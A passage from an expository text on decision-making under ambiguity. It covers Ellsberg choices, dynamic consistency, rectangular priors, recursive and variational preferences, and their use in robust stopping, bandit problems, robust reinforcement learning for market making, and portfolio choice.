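E[U] = P(E) × E[U | E] + P(not E) × E[U | not E].

If two bets pay the same outside an event E, that part of their expected utility is equal, so the bet that is better beforehand is also better after news of E. This is an instance of the sure-thing principle. Siniscalchi notes in *Two out of three ain't bad* that consequentialism and dynamic consistency together are equivalent to the sure-thing principle together with Savage's rule for updating.

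Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, use this to argue against treating Ellsberg's choices as rational. Each choice looks harmless by itself, but every way of extending the choices to a second decision leads to behaviour that most economists would call absurd.

Suppose Ben can either bet now or hear, for free, whether the ball is yellow and then bet. If he foresees that the news will make him switch, hearing it leaves him with a bet on red or yellow, which is worth $33.33 to him today. Betting now is worth $66.67 to him, so he would pay up to $33.33 not to hear the news. An expected-utility maximiser never pays to avoid free information, since they can always ignore it.

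If Ben doesn't foresee the switch, he can lose money for certain. Suppose he owns the bet on red or yellow. He will pay $30 to exchange it for the bet on black or yellow. If he then learns the ball isn't yellow, he will pay another $30 to switch back, which leaves him with his original bet and $60 less. If the ball is yellow, both bets win and he has wasted $30.

Ben could instead force himself to keep to his plan, but then money he has already spent affects his choices. Suppose he will bet on red or on black after hearing that the ball isn't yellow, and can first pay $30 for an extra $100 prize if the ball is yellow. Without the extra prize, his best plan is red, worth $33.33. With it, his best plan is black, worth $66.67 − $30 = $36.67. Once he knows the ball isn't yellow, the extra prize is worthless and he can't get the $30 back. Yet to follow his plan he must bet on black if he paid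 and on red if he didn't.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein add that a set of priors without a workable updating rule is not a belief in the sense that economists and game theorists need. They attribute Ellsberg's choices to people misapplying a good rule of thumb, avoiding bets with unknown odds, to an experimenter's urn. The rule is good outside the laboratory because whoever offers a bet there can often manipulate the odds.

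One defence of Ben is that he can sensibly arrange not to hear the news, just as a smoker can sensibly throw away a packet of cigarettes. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reject the comparison because a smoker's craving is physiological, whereas Ben built his decision model to help himself think and can revise it when he finds that it defeats his plans.

### Replies

Siniscalchi answers that Ben isn't averse to information. If Ben hears the news before betting, he learns something but also loses the power to commit himself, because his later self makes the choice. If he could hear the news and still bind himself to a plan, information would never hurt, since he could ignore it.

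A variant of the example separates the two effects. Without news, Ben can bet only on "red or yellow", worth $33.33, or on black alone, worth nothing. News lets him choose differently depending on whether the ball is yellow. If he could commit, he would choose black when it isn't yellow and win automatically when it is. This plan is worth $66.67, so the news would be valuable. But he knows he would choose red if the ball weren't yellow. That leaves him with "red or yellow" again, so his inability to commit exactly cancels the value of the news.

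As for the smoker, Siniscalchi argues that a decision theorist should study only preferences that a person still holds after reflection. Anyone who dislikes what their model recommends can discard the model. If Ben has reflected and still prefers red after the news, the critics' complaint that he should be consistent expresses their own taste. Siniscalchi agrees with the critics about people who fail to foresee their own switches, since such people can end up with less money whatever happens.

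The reply shows that an ambiguity-averse person can plan coherently, but Ben still gives up $33.33 of value whenever he has to hear the news first. Siniscalchi also doubts that rules of thumb explain Ellsberg's pattern, because it appears across countries, age groups and backgrounds, and some experiments have tried to control for suspicion.

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, question the case for a single probability. Savage's axioms require a person's beliefs to be consistent with one another but don't restrict their content. A person who gives zero probability to the claim that smoking is harmful, and keeps it at zero whatever the evidence, violates none of the axioms. Gilboa and colleagues think that rational beliefs must also have some justification in data or reasoning. They argue that choosing a probability without such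 justification and acting on it means pretending to know something.

Gilboa and colleagues give the example of a health official deciding whether to add a vaccine to the standard package for newborns. The vaccine prevents some deaths and causes others, and nobody knows the probabilities. The official will have to face bereaved parents whatever happens, and "I picked 90%" would be a poor explanation. Gilboa and colleagues find the sure-thing principle very appealing and accept that a worst-case rule violates it. They conclude that there may be no perfectly rational choice here, only a trade-off between consistency and justification. Another approach is to rank options only where the evidence allows it, and otherwise stay with a default such as existing medical practice.

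This is a strong objection to the idea that a single prior is enough for rationality. It is weaker as a defence of any particular set of priors, since the boundaries of a set can be as arbitrary as a single number. Part of their case also doesn't apply to Ben. They observe that in the two-urn problem, a violation of the sure-thing principle involves an artificial event, "black from one urn and red from the other, or the reverse", which nobody observes because the person draws from only one urn. In the three-colour urn, the corresponding event is "yellow", which anyone can observe.

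In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that existing theories fail to justify Ellsberg's choices as rational, but doesn't return to a single probability. Nehring proposes that a rational person seeks robust choices rather than avoiding ambiguity. On this view, robust choice depends on context, so it can legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions.

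### Rectangular sets of priors

According to Siniscalchi, a modeller who allows for ambiguity can have any two of consequentialism, dynamic consistency and full freedom in representing attitudes to ambiguity. Applied modellers most often give up some of that freedom.

Epstein and Schneider (2003) proved that multiple-priors preferences are dynamically consistent if and only if each set of priors is rectangular and the person updates it prior by prior with Bayes's rule. Suppose the news will be either E₁ or E₂. A set is rectangular if it contains every probability of the form

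αQ₁ + (1 − α)Q₂,

where α is any probability that the set allows for E₁, Q₁ is any belief that it allows after E₁, and Q₂ is any belief that it allows after E₂. The three parts vary independently. The worst case therefore splits into stages:

V = min over α of { αm₁ + (1 − α)m₂ },

where m₁ and m₂ are the worst-case values after each piece of news. Improving a bet's value after E₁ can never lower its value beforehand, which rules out Ben's kind of reversal.

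Ben's original set is not rectangular. The probability that the ball isn't yellow ranges from 1/3 to 1, and so does the probability of red given that it isn't yellow. But the two are linked, because more black balls raise the first and lower the second, and their product is always 1/3. A rectangular set includes every combination of the two, so red can have any probability from 1/9 to 1, and "black or yellow" can have probability 0. With this set, Ben's values before the news are 0 for "black or yellow" and 1/3 of the prize for "red or yellow", so his first choice reverses and matches his choice after the news.

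This way of becoming consistent has serious drawbacks. Ben no longer makes one of Ellsberg's choices, and he takes seriously the possibility that all the balls are red, although he knows that exactly 30 of the 90 are. The condition is much more natural when each stage has its own source of uncertainty, such as draws from unrelated urns. It also lets a planner, or an algorithm for sequential problems, work backwards from the last stage.

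Whether a set of priors is rectangular depends on what the news is about, so a set that is rectangular for news about yellow generally isn't rectangular for news about black. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022) point out in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model* that requiring both properties for every way of dividing the states implies the sure-thing principle.

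### Penalties that add up over time

Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006) gave the corresponding condition for variational preferences in a second paper that year. Let q be the probabilities that a belief Q gives to the possible news, and let Qᵢ be what Q becomes after news i. Leaving discounting aside, the ambiguity index must satisfy

c(Q) = γ(q) + Σ qᵢcᵢ(Qᵢ).

Here cᵢ is the index that the person will use after news i, and γ(q) is the smallest penalty on any belief that assigns probabilities q to the news. This is the no-gain condition. We can think of the minimum in the variational formula as the choice of an opponent who picks Q to hurt the person but incurs the penalty c(Q). Under the condition, the opponent gains nothing by fixing all of Q in advance instead of choosing one stage at a time. If c takes only the values 0 and infinity, the condition is rectangularity.

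Relative entropy satisfies it because of the chain rule that Hashidate used to separate doubt about models from doubt about states:

θR(Q‖P′) = θR(q‖p′) + Σ qᵢθR(Qᵢ‖P′ᵢ),

where p′ and P′ᵢ are the corresponding parts of the reference belief. The first term is γ(q), and cᵢ is the same entropy penalty around the updated reference belief. So a person with multiplier preferences updates P′ by Bayes's rule, keeps θ and never abandons a plan.

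Mean–variance preferences fail the condition. Their Gini penalty also splits into stages, but it gives the later penalty a weight of qᵢ²/p′ᵢ instead of qᵢ, where p′ᵢ is the probability of news i under the reference belief and qᵢ is its probability under a pessimistic belief. If these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.8, the weight is 1.28 instead of 0.8, so the person plans with a different penalty from the one they act on after the news arrives.

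Entropy doesn't solve the problem with Ben's choices either. Multiplier preferences produce those choices only if the state is the number of black balls rather than the colour drawn. The news that the ball isn't yellow then concerns the known-odds draw as well as the state, so the chain rule for states no longer applies.

Suppose that the urn contains either no black balls or 60, equally likely, with θ = 0.1 and a prize of utility 1. Before the news, "black or yellow" is worth 0.667 and "red or yellow" 0.403. After the news, the weights on the two compositions become ¼ and ¾, and black is worth 0.138 and red 0.362, so the preference reverses again.

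### Smooth preferences and the timing of news

The same numbers apply to the smooth model with exponential g, because the two formulas coincide when the models are the compositions. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji later proposed a recursive version, which is consistent by construction. At each stage the person updates the weights μ on the models and applies the smooth formula to the possible values at the next stage.

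| Rule | Before: black or yellow | Before: red or yellow | After: black | After: red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's priors, whole bet at once | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Rectangular priors | 0 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Smooth, whole bet at once | 0.667 | 0.403 | 0.138 | 0.362 |
| Smooth, stage by stage | 0.207 | 0.430 | 0.138 | 0.362 |

Valuing the bet stage by stage removes the reversal but, like using a rectangular set, does so by changing the first choice. The choice changes because the person applies caution to each stage separately and no longer notices that yellow makes up for any shortfall in black.

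Savochkin and colleagues asked when a smooth preference over whole bets can be consistent without this change. For a smooth, strictly concave g, and news that leaves at least two states possible, they found three cases. In two nearly trivial cases, the person sees no ambiguity either about which news will come or about what follows it. In the third, g must be exponential and the beliefs must meet a demanding condition, that the ranking of bets after some news doesn't depend on how likely the news was.

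With exponential g, a person's beliefs about how likely some news is must be oddly linked to their beliefs about what follows it. If the news is more likely, more of their utility depends on what follows, so they become more cautious about it, and their beliefs about it must be less spread out to compensate. In an example from Savochkin and colleagues, some news has probability 1/3 or 2/3. If it is 1/3, a particular state then follows with probability 1/3 or 2/3, equally likely. If it is 2/3, half the weight on those two values must move to 1/2. It is hard to think of evidence that would produce such beliefs.

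Recursive models also affect how a person feels about the timing of news that they can't act on. Strzalecki (2013), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Recursive Models of Ambiguity Aversion*, studies preferences of the form

Vₜ = u(cₜ) + βI(Vₜ₊₁),

where cₜ is consumption, β is a discount factor and I turns uncertain future values into one number. Suppose that a bet pays in two periods. If the person learns the result only then, its value next period is βI(U). If they learn it next period, they face the uncertain amount βU today, which is worth I(βU). With an entropy penalty, θ = 1, β = 0.9 and the bet on red from Urn I, the late version gives 0.342 and the early one 0.352, so the person prefers to know early. With priors from 0.4 to 0.6, both give 0.36.

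Indifference to timing requires I(k + βU) = k + βI(U) for every k, the amount of utility that the person will receive next period anyway. Adding a constant to utility or scaling it must therefore do the same to I, as certainty independence implies. Strzalecki proves that, of these ambiguity-averse models, only maxmin expected utility implies indifference to timing. Economists who use another one to explain asset prices therefore can't easily tell whether ambiguity aversion or a preference for early news is responsible.

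Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2023) find in *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* that if recursive preferences are also monotone across states, an equal gain in utility in every state can't change a person's caution. If the preferences are also convex, they must be variational. Many of Baillon and Placido's students became less cautious as their prospects improved, which doesn't fit this result.

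### Keeping the plan, or planning around oneself

A person who wants to keep both of Ellsberg's choices has to give up consequentialism or dynamic consistency. Hanany and Klibanoff (2008), in *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences*, give up consequentialism. They characterise, for a range of models including the smooth and variational ones, the updating rules that keep the original plan optimal after the news.

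In Ben's case, one such rule discards every composition with fewer than 15 black balls. Given that the ball isn't yellow, black then has a probability of at least 15/45 = 1/3, which is also the lowest probability of red, so Ben is content to stay with black. If he had planned to bet on red, he would have discarded nothing. The rule depends on his plan and on the options he had at the start.

Siniscalchi's objection is that such a person's ambiguity depends on prizes they can no longer win. Suppose Ben knows that the urn has at most 30 black balls, and will bet on red or black if he learns that the ball isn't yellow. If yellow pays nothing, red is his best plan and he keeps every composition, so after the news a bet on black is worth nothing to him. If yellow pays $100, black is as good a plan as red. To make black optimal after the news, he must discard every composition except the one with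 30 black balls, and the bet is then worth $50. He receives the same news about the same urn, but sees ambiguity in one case and none in the other. This fits badly with Ellsberg's idea that ambiguity depends on the quality of one's information.

Siniscalchi prefers to give up dynamic consistency and have people plan around their own future choices, an approach that Robert Strotz introduced in the 1950s for changing tastes. The person works out what they will do after each piece of news, then chooses the best plan among those they will carry out. For Ben, this means betting before he hears anything. The approach allows any attitude to ambiguity and any updating rule, and nobody has to distort their beliefs. The drawback is that Ben will sometimes pay to avoid information or to restrict his own later choices.

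### Probability weighting over time

Someone who weights known probabilities has a similar problem even without ambiguity. Suppose Clara has ψ(p) = p² and can win a prize of utility 1 on a coin toss, with a second toss if she loses the first. Her overall chance of winning is ¾, so the offer is worth 0.75² = 0.5625 as a single lottery. If she values it stage by stage, the second toss is worth 0.5² = 0.25, and the whole offer is worth 0.25 + 0.25 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.4375.

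The gap can make her abandon a plan. Suppose that after losing the first toss she can take a sure utility of 0.3 instead of tossing again. Before the first toss, planning to take the sure amount is worth 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.475 and planning to toss again is worth 0.5625, so she plans to toss again. Once she has lost, the second toss is worth only 0.25, so she takes the sure amount. The same happens for any sure utility between 0.25 and about 0.417.

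Rectangular priors don't help here because none of the odds are unknown. Clara would be consistent if she valued every lottery stage by stage, as Segal's theory values compound lotteries, but then the timing of the tosses would matter to her. Strzalecki cites a 1989 result by Soo Hong Chew and Larry Epstein that, when the odds are known, expected utility is the only rule in their class under which timing doesn't matter. A nonlinear ψ therefore removes the indifference to timing that a set of priors preserves.

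Laeven and Stadje's theory is static. No news arrives between the state and the draw, and the theory has no rule for updating c or for applying ψ to a draw that happens in stages. A stage-by-stage version would need an index that satisfies the no-gain condition. It would also have to drop neutrality, since Clara's two tosses and a single ¾ chance have the same odds in every state but would no longer have the same value.

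## Robust stopping, bandits and control

Variational preferences can guide a long plan if the person applies them one step at a time. Suppose that taking action a in state x earns a reward r and leads to a new state x′, whose odds are ambiguous. The value V of the best plan then satisfies

V(x) = max over a of min over Q of { E_Q[r + βV(x′)] + c(Q) }.

Here β is the discount factor, Q is a probability for the next state only, and c can differ between states and actions. For each action, the person finds the belief that does the most harm net of its penalty, and then picks the action that holds up best. With a single known probability in place of the minimum, this is the equation that Richard Bellman introduced in the 1950s, so we can call it a penalised Bellman equation. If the penalty is relative entropy, the worst belief drops out:

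V(x) = max over a of −θ log E_P′[exp(−(r + βV(x′))/θ)].

The person can choose Q afresh at every step because penalties that add up in this way satisfy the no-gain condition.

A planner can solve the equation by guessing V, computing the right-hand side and using the result as the next guess. This works because the axioms of monotonicity and weak certainty independence imply that if two guesses differ by at most k in every state, the results differ by at most βk. With β = 0.9, 44 rounds cut any error by a factor of 100.

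### Taking an offer or waiting

The simplest sequential problem is deciding when to stop. Suppose a person can take 0.45 now or wait, without discounting, for a draw that pays 1 or 0 with equal probability under the reference model. An ambiguity-neutral person waits, because the draw is worth 0.5. With an entropy penalty and θ = 1, waiting is worth only 0.38, so the person takes the offer. They wait only if θ is above about 2.5. At that threshold, the worst-case probability of success is about 0.4. If the person may draw once more after getting 0, waiting is worth 0.64 at θ = 1, so they wait.

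When the payoff from stopping is known, ambiguity aversion lowers only the value of waiting, so an ambiguity-averse person stops no later than an ambiguity-neutral person with the same reference belief. *Reflected Backward Stochastic Difference Equations and Optimal Stopping Problems under g-expectation* (2013) gives an example in which an owner who knew the odds would hold an asset until the final date, but an owner facing ambiguity may sell earlier.

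With a set of priors, the natural method is to work backwards. On the last date, the value is the payoff. On each earlier date, it is the larger of the payoff from stopping and the worst-case expectation of the next date's value. The person stops as soon as the payoff from stopping equals the value. Riedel (2007), in *Optimal Stopping under Ambiguity*, showed that this method fails in general but works if the set is time-consistent (also called rectangular).

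For example, suppose a contract pays 1 if a price falls on the first day and rises on the second. The probability of a rise, p, is the same on both days and lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The contract pays with probability p(1 − p), which is at least 0.24. Working backwards gives a lower value, 0.16, because the worst-case probability is 0.4 both for a rise on the second day and for a fall on the first. Someone who could sell the contract for 0.20 would keep it under the first calculation and sell it under the second. A rectangular set removes the conflict by allowing p to be 0.6 on the first day and 0.4 on the second, so both calculations give 0.16.

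Riedel (2009), in *Optimal Stopping With Multiple Priors*, also proved a minimax theorem. The best worst-case value over all stopping rules equals the lowest optimal value of the ordinary stopping problem under any single prior in the set. An ambiguity-averse person can therefore follow the plan of an ambiguity-neutral person with one particular prior. According to *Multiple-prior valuation of cash flows subject to capital requirements* (2021), this result holds if the set is rectangular, its priors agree on which events are possible, and it satisfies a compactness condition.

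That prior is easy to find if the payoff always rises with the price, because it then gives the price the lowest chance each day of rising. It is harder to find for the two-day contract, whose owner fears a rise on the first day and a fall on the second. Riedel found the same kind of switch for barrier options, which come into force or lapse when a price crosses a set level.

People who weight known probabilities may not carry out their own stopping plans, as Clara's coin tosses showed. Jin and Yang (2026), in *General Optimal Stopping without Time Consistency*, study stopping for people with inconsistent preferences who plan around their own later choices. With finitely many dates, such a person can solve the problem by working backwards from the last date. In more general time settings, Jin and Yang's procedure may never end unless the problem meets further conditions.

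### The seller's side

A cautious option seller guards against models in which the holder does well, because the seller then loses. *Robust Multiple Stopping* (Laeven, Schoenmakers and colleagues, 2020) therefore takes the highest expected payoff over a set of models, whereas a cautious holder would take the lowest. It also covers contracts with several exercise rights, such as an energy contract that lets the buyer change the purchased quantity a few times. Each exercise earns a payoff and leaves a contract with one right fewer, so the problem is a sequence of single stopping problems.

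Any exercise rule gives a lower bound on the contract's value. Letting the holder choose the date with hindsight gives an upper bound, but usually a loose one. For example, suppose the holder chooses between 0.45 now and a draw that pays 1 on success and 0 on failure, where the probability of success ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 across the priors. From the seller's side, the contract is worth 0.6. A holder with hindsight would take 1 after a success and 0.45 otherwise, which is worth up to 0.78.

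A side bet that gains 0.4 on success and loses 0.6 on failure closes the gap. Its highest expected payoff over the priors is exactly zero, and subtracting it from the payoff of waiting leaves 0.6 after either result. Hindsight is then useless, so the bound falls to 0.6. Laeven and colleagues prove that a suitable collection of side bets always closes the gap, on every path and with any number of rights. When a side bet is close to the ideal one, the bound barely varies between simulated paths, so the simulation is accurate.

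The resulting algorithm computes lower and upper bounds that converge to the true value. The computation needed for the upper bounds grows only in proportion to the number of exercise rights. In the numerical examples, allowing for ambiguity mattered especially when the holder had several rights.

### Which project to advance

In a bandit problem, a person has several projects and can advance only one per period, while the others stay as they are. Medical trials and research portfolios are common examples. John Gittins showed in the 1970s that an expected-utility maximiser can give each project its own index and always advance the project with the highest index. The index is the steady income per period that would just persuade the person to set the project aside.

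Chen and Urgun (2026), in *Schedules and Prioritization*, derive bandit problems from preferences over the ways in which a single project might unfold. Under their key axiom, two equally good ways of starting a project remain equally good when the same continuation follows both. This implies that an equal gain in every possible continuation raises the project's value by that same (discounted) amount, which is the familiar rule for constants. Without this rule, the person's evaluation of uncertainty would change the size of a charge per unit of time, and a single number could not represent a project's priority for the next period.

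Adding uncertainty aversion gives variational preferences and a penalised index:

index = sup over τ of inf over Q of E_Q[ Σ βᵗu(xₜ) + Σ βᵗ⁺¹c(Qₜ) ] / E_Q[ Σ βᵗ ].

Here τ is a rule for when to stop the project, the sums run over the periods before it stops, and Qₜ is the belief about the step after period t. Without the penalty and the minimum over Q, the formula is Gittins's index, the highest attainable ratio of discounted reward to discounted time.

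Suppose a project pays nothing in its first period and then turns out either good, paying 1 in every later period, or bad, paying nothing. Each outcome has a reference probability of 1/2. The table shows the project's index for two discount factors.

| Attitude to ambiguity | β = 0.8 | β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.667 | 0.980 |
| Priors from 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.615 | 0.975 |
| Entropy penalty, θ = 1 | 0.493 | 0.686 |

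A patient person has much to gain from a good project and loses only one period by trying a project, so the first two indices approach 1. The entropy index stays below 0.7 because a good project is now worth up to 100 units of utility and θ = 1 implies extreme caution at such stakes.

Chen and Urgun state that advancing the project with the highest index is optimal for every rule that satisfies the condition on constants. The entropy penalty is a counterexample. Let β = 0.8 and θ = 1, and add another project that pays 0.5 once and nothing afterwards. Its index is 0.5, just above the uncertain project's 0.493, so the index rule takes the 0.5 first, which is worth 0.939. Under Chen and Urgun's Bellman equation, trying the uncertain project first and falling back on the 0.5 is worth 0.946. The index compares the uncertain project with a steady income, which limits the loss if the project is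 bad. A single payment of 0.5 limits the loss much less, so more is at stake, and the entropy discount does not grow in proportion to the stake. With priors from 0.4 to 0.6 instead, the discount is proportional to the stake and the index gives the right order in this example.

Even where indices work, the ambiguity has to be local to each project. If the person considers a single worst case for all projects jointly, the worst belief about one project can depend on the state of the others. The value of advancing that project then depends on the whole collection, even if the projects are otherwise unrelated. Chen and Urgun defend local ambiguity with everyday examples such as a work task and a household repair, which compete for time but share no uncertainty. The defence is weaker for two drugs that rely on the same unproven mechanism.

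### Worst cases in reinforcement learning

A Markov decision process is a sequential problem in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Reinforcement learning looks for good policies in such problems, usually from data or a simulator, and a policy may do badly if the real probabilities differ from those it was learned from. Robust Markov decision processes let the probabilities vary within a set, and use the penalised Bellman equation with a penalty of zero inside the set and infinity outside it. *Robustness in Sequential Decision Making Under Evolving Uncertainty* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2005 papers among the early work, one by Garud Iyengar and the other by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui.

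Chen, Nguyen and colleagues apply the idea to a market maker, who quotes prices for buying and selling a stock and earns the difference, but risks being left holding the stock. They estimate a reference model of the market and allow, separately for each state and action, any distribution within a given Sinkhorn distance of it. This distance measures how much probability is moved from the reference outcomes to others and how far, plus an entropy term that spreads the moved probability over many outcomes. Because the distributions can vary separately, the set is rectangular. They prove that the robust equation has a unique solution and that repeated substitution converges to it. Duality replaces the search over distributions with a search over a single number, in a formula that again contains the logarithm of an average exponential.

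The size of the set and the weight of the entropy term were chosen on validation data, once for the highest average profit and once for the highest Sharpe ratio, which is average profit divided by its standard deviation. In six simulated markets, the policy tuned for the Sharpe ratio cut the standard deviation of profit by 20% to 45%, while the change in average profit ranged from +0.2% to −10.4%. Tests on real stock prices gave larger effects. Each cell in the table shows average profit, followed by the Sharpe ratio.

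| Stock | Not robust | Robust, tuned for profit | Robust, tuned for Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, 2019 | 3,298; 1.56 | 3,239; 1.39 | 693; 4.74 |
| Tesla, 2020 | 1,394; 1.57 | 1,547; 2.41 | 1,067; 3.95 |
| Apple, 2020 | 419; 1.87 | 468; 4.55 | 207; 5.52 |
| Twilio, 2020 | −74; −0.08 | 92; 0.43 | −152; −0.27 |
| McCormick, 2020 | −669; −0.73 | −610; −0.74 | −721; −0.79 |

Robustness can lower average profit. The safest policy gave up 79% of the profit for Tesla in 2019 and about half for Apple in 2020. But robustness raised average profit in several cases, because the 2020 market differed from the training data. It helped less with McCormick and Twilio, which trade less often, and Chen, Nguyen and colleagues conclude from only four stocks that caution costs more where there are few chances to trade.

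They interpret the size of the set as the amount of uncertainty the market maker accepts as plausible, and the entropy weight as how conservatively the market maker responds. The entropy weight had the larger effect on the quotes. The two roles are not fully separate, because the entropy weight also determines how far the perturbed outcomes spread from the reference ones, and so which scenarios count as plausible.

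*Robust Exploratory Stopping Under Ambiguity in Reinforcement Learning* (Ye, Wong and Park, 2025) studies stopping problems in continuous time with an agent that has to learn. The agent explores by randomising between stopping and continuing. The probability of stopping is a logistic function of the gap between the reward for stopping and the value of the problem, and a parameter sets how much the agent explores. The agent's worst-case expectation is a minimum over beliefs with a penalty that accumulates over time, though the paper's conditions make that penalty either zero or infinite.

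Ye and colleagues prove that a stopping rule derived from this random policy converges to the best robust rule as exploration fades and the agent can stop at an ever faster rate. They also prove that alternating between evaluating and improving the policy converges. They test the method numerically by valuing American options, which the holder can exercise at any time, and include cases where the assumed dividend rate is wrong.

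### A portfolio without rectangular beliefs

Rectangular sets are poorly suited to problems where the unknown is a single fixed number, such as a stock's long-run expected return. *Nonconcave Portfolio Choice under Smooth Ambiguity* (Borgonovo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) solves such a problem without rectangularity. A fund manager earns a small fixed fee plus 20% of the fund's final value above a threshold. The stock's expected return is either 3% or 9% a year, with prior weights of 0.2 and 0.8, and the manager learns about it from prices over ten years.

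With an exponential g, the smooth model is equivalent to choosing the worst weights on the two returns, subject to an entropy penalty. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the manager can reverse the order of the problem, first solving an ordinary Bayesian investment problem for each possible pair of weights and then finding the pair with the lowest penalised value. With two possible returns, the last step is a search over one number. The table shows the resulting weight on the 9% return.

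| θ | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the 9% return | 0.791 | 0.694 | 0.563 | 0.294 | 0.108 |

A lower weight makes the manager hold less of the stock. The contract encourages gambling because the manager shares in gains above the threshold but not in losses below it, and ambiguity aversion partly offsets this incentive.

Borgonovo and colleagues describe the reversed problem as dynamically consistent. This holds if the manager keeps the weights found at the start and updates them by Bayes's rule. A manager who solved the problem again after five years would usually find different worst-case weights, because the remaining stakes would differ. The method resembles Hanany and Klibanoff's updating rules in that beliefs after the news depend on the original plan.

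### Choosing the penalty

The axioms justify the form of the Bellman equation and guarantee that it has a solution, but they allow any value of θ. In the fund manager example, halving θ from 0.5 to 0.25 lowers the manager's weight on the high return from above 50% to below 30%. A modeller also cannot carry θ over from one problem to another without adjusting for the stakes and the horizon, as the bandit example showed.

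We can check a value of θ by asking how easily data could rule out the worst belief it produces. For the draw that pays 1 or 0, the worst belief puts the probability of getting 1 at about 0.4 when θ = 2.5 and 0.27 when θ = 1. Suppose the person has seen 100 past draws and uses a likelihood test to decide between the worst belief and even odds. The test picks the wrong one about one time in six at θ = 2.5, but less than one time in a hundred at θ = 1. A person with this record who still uses θ = 1 is guarding against a belief that the data have almost ruled out.

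The check gives much less guidance about stock returns. If a stock's annual volatility is 30%, as in the fund manager's problem, the same test on ten years of prices would give the wrong answer about 38% of the time when distinguishing an expected return of 3% from one of 9%. The data could not rule out even a very pessimistic belief between these two returns, so the choice of θ in that problem remains mostly a matter of taste.

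Chen, Nguyen and colleagues tune on past performance, which avoids asking about taste, but the result depends on the measure of performance. In all six simulated markets, tuning for profit selected a set 40,000 times smaller and an entropy weight ten times smaller than tuning for the Sharpe ratio did. Both settings describe preferences that satisfy the axioms.
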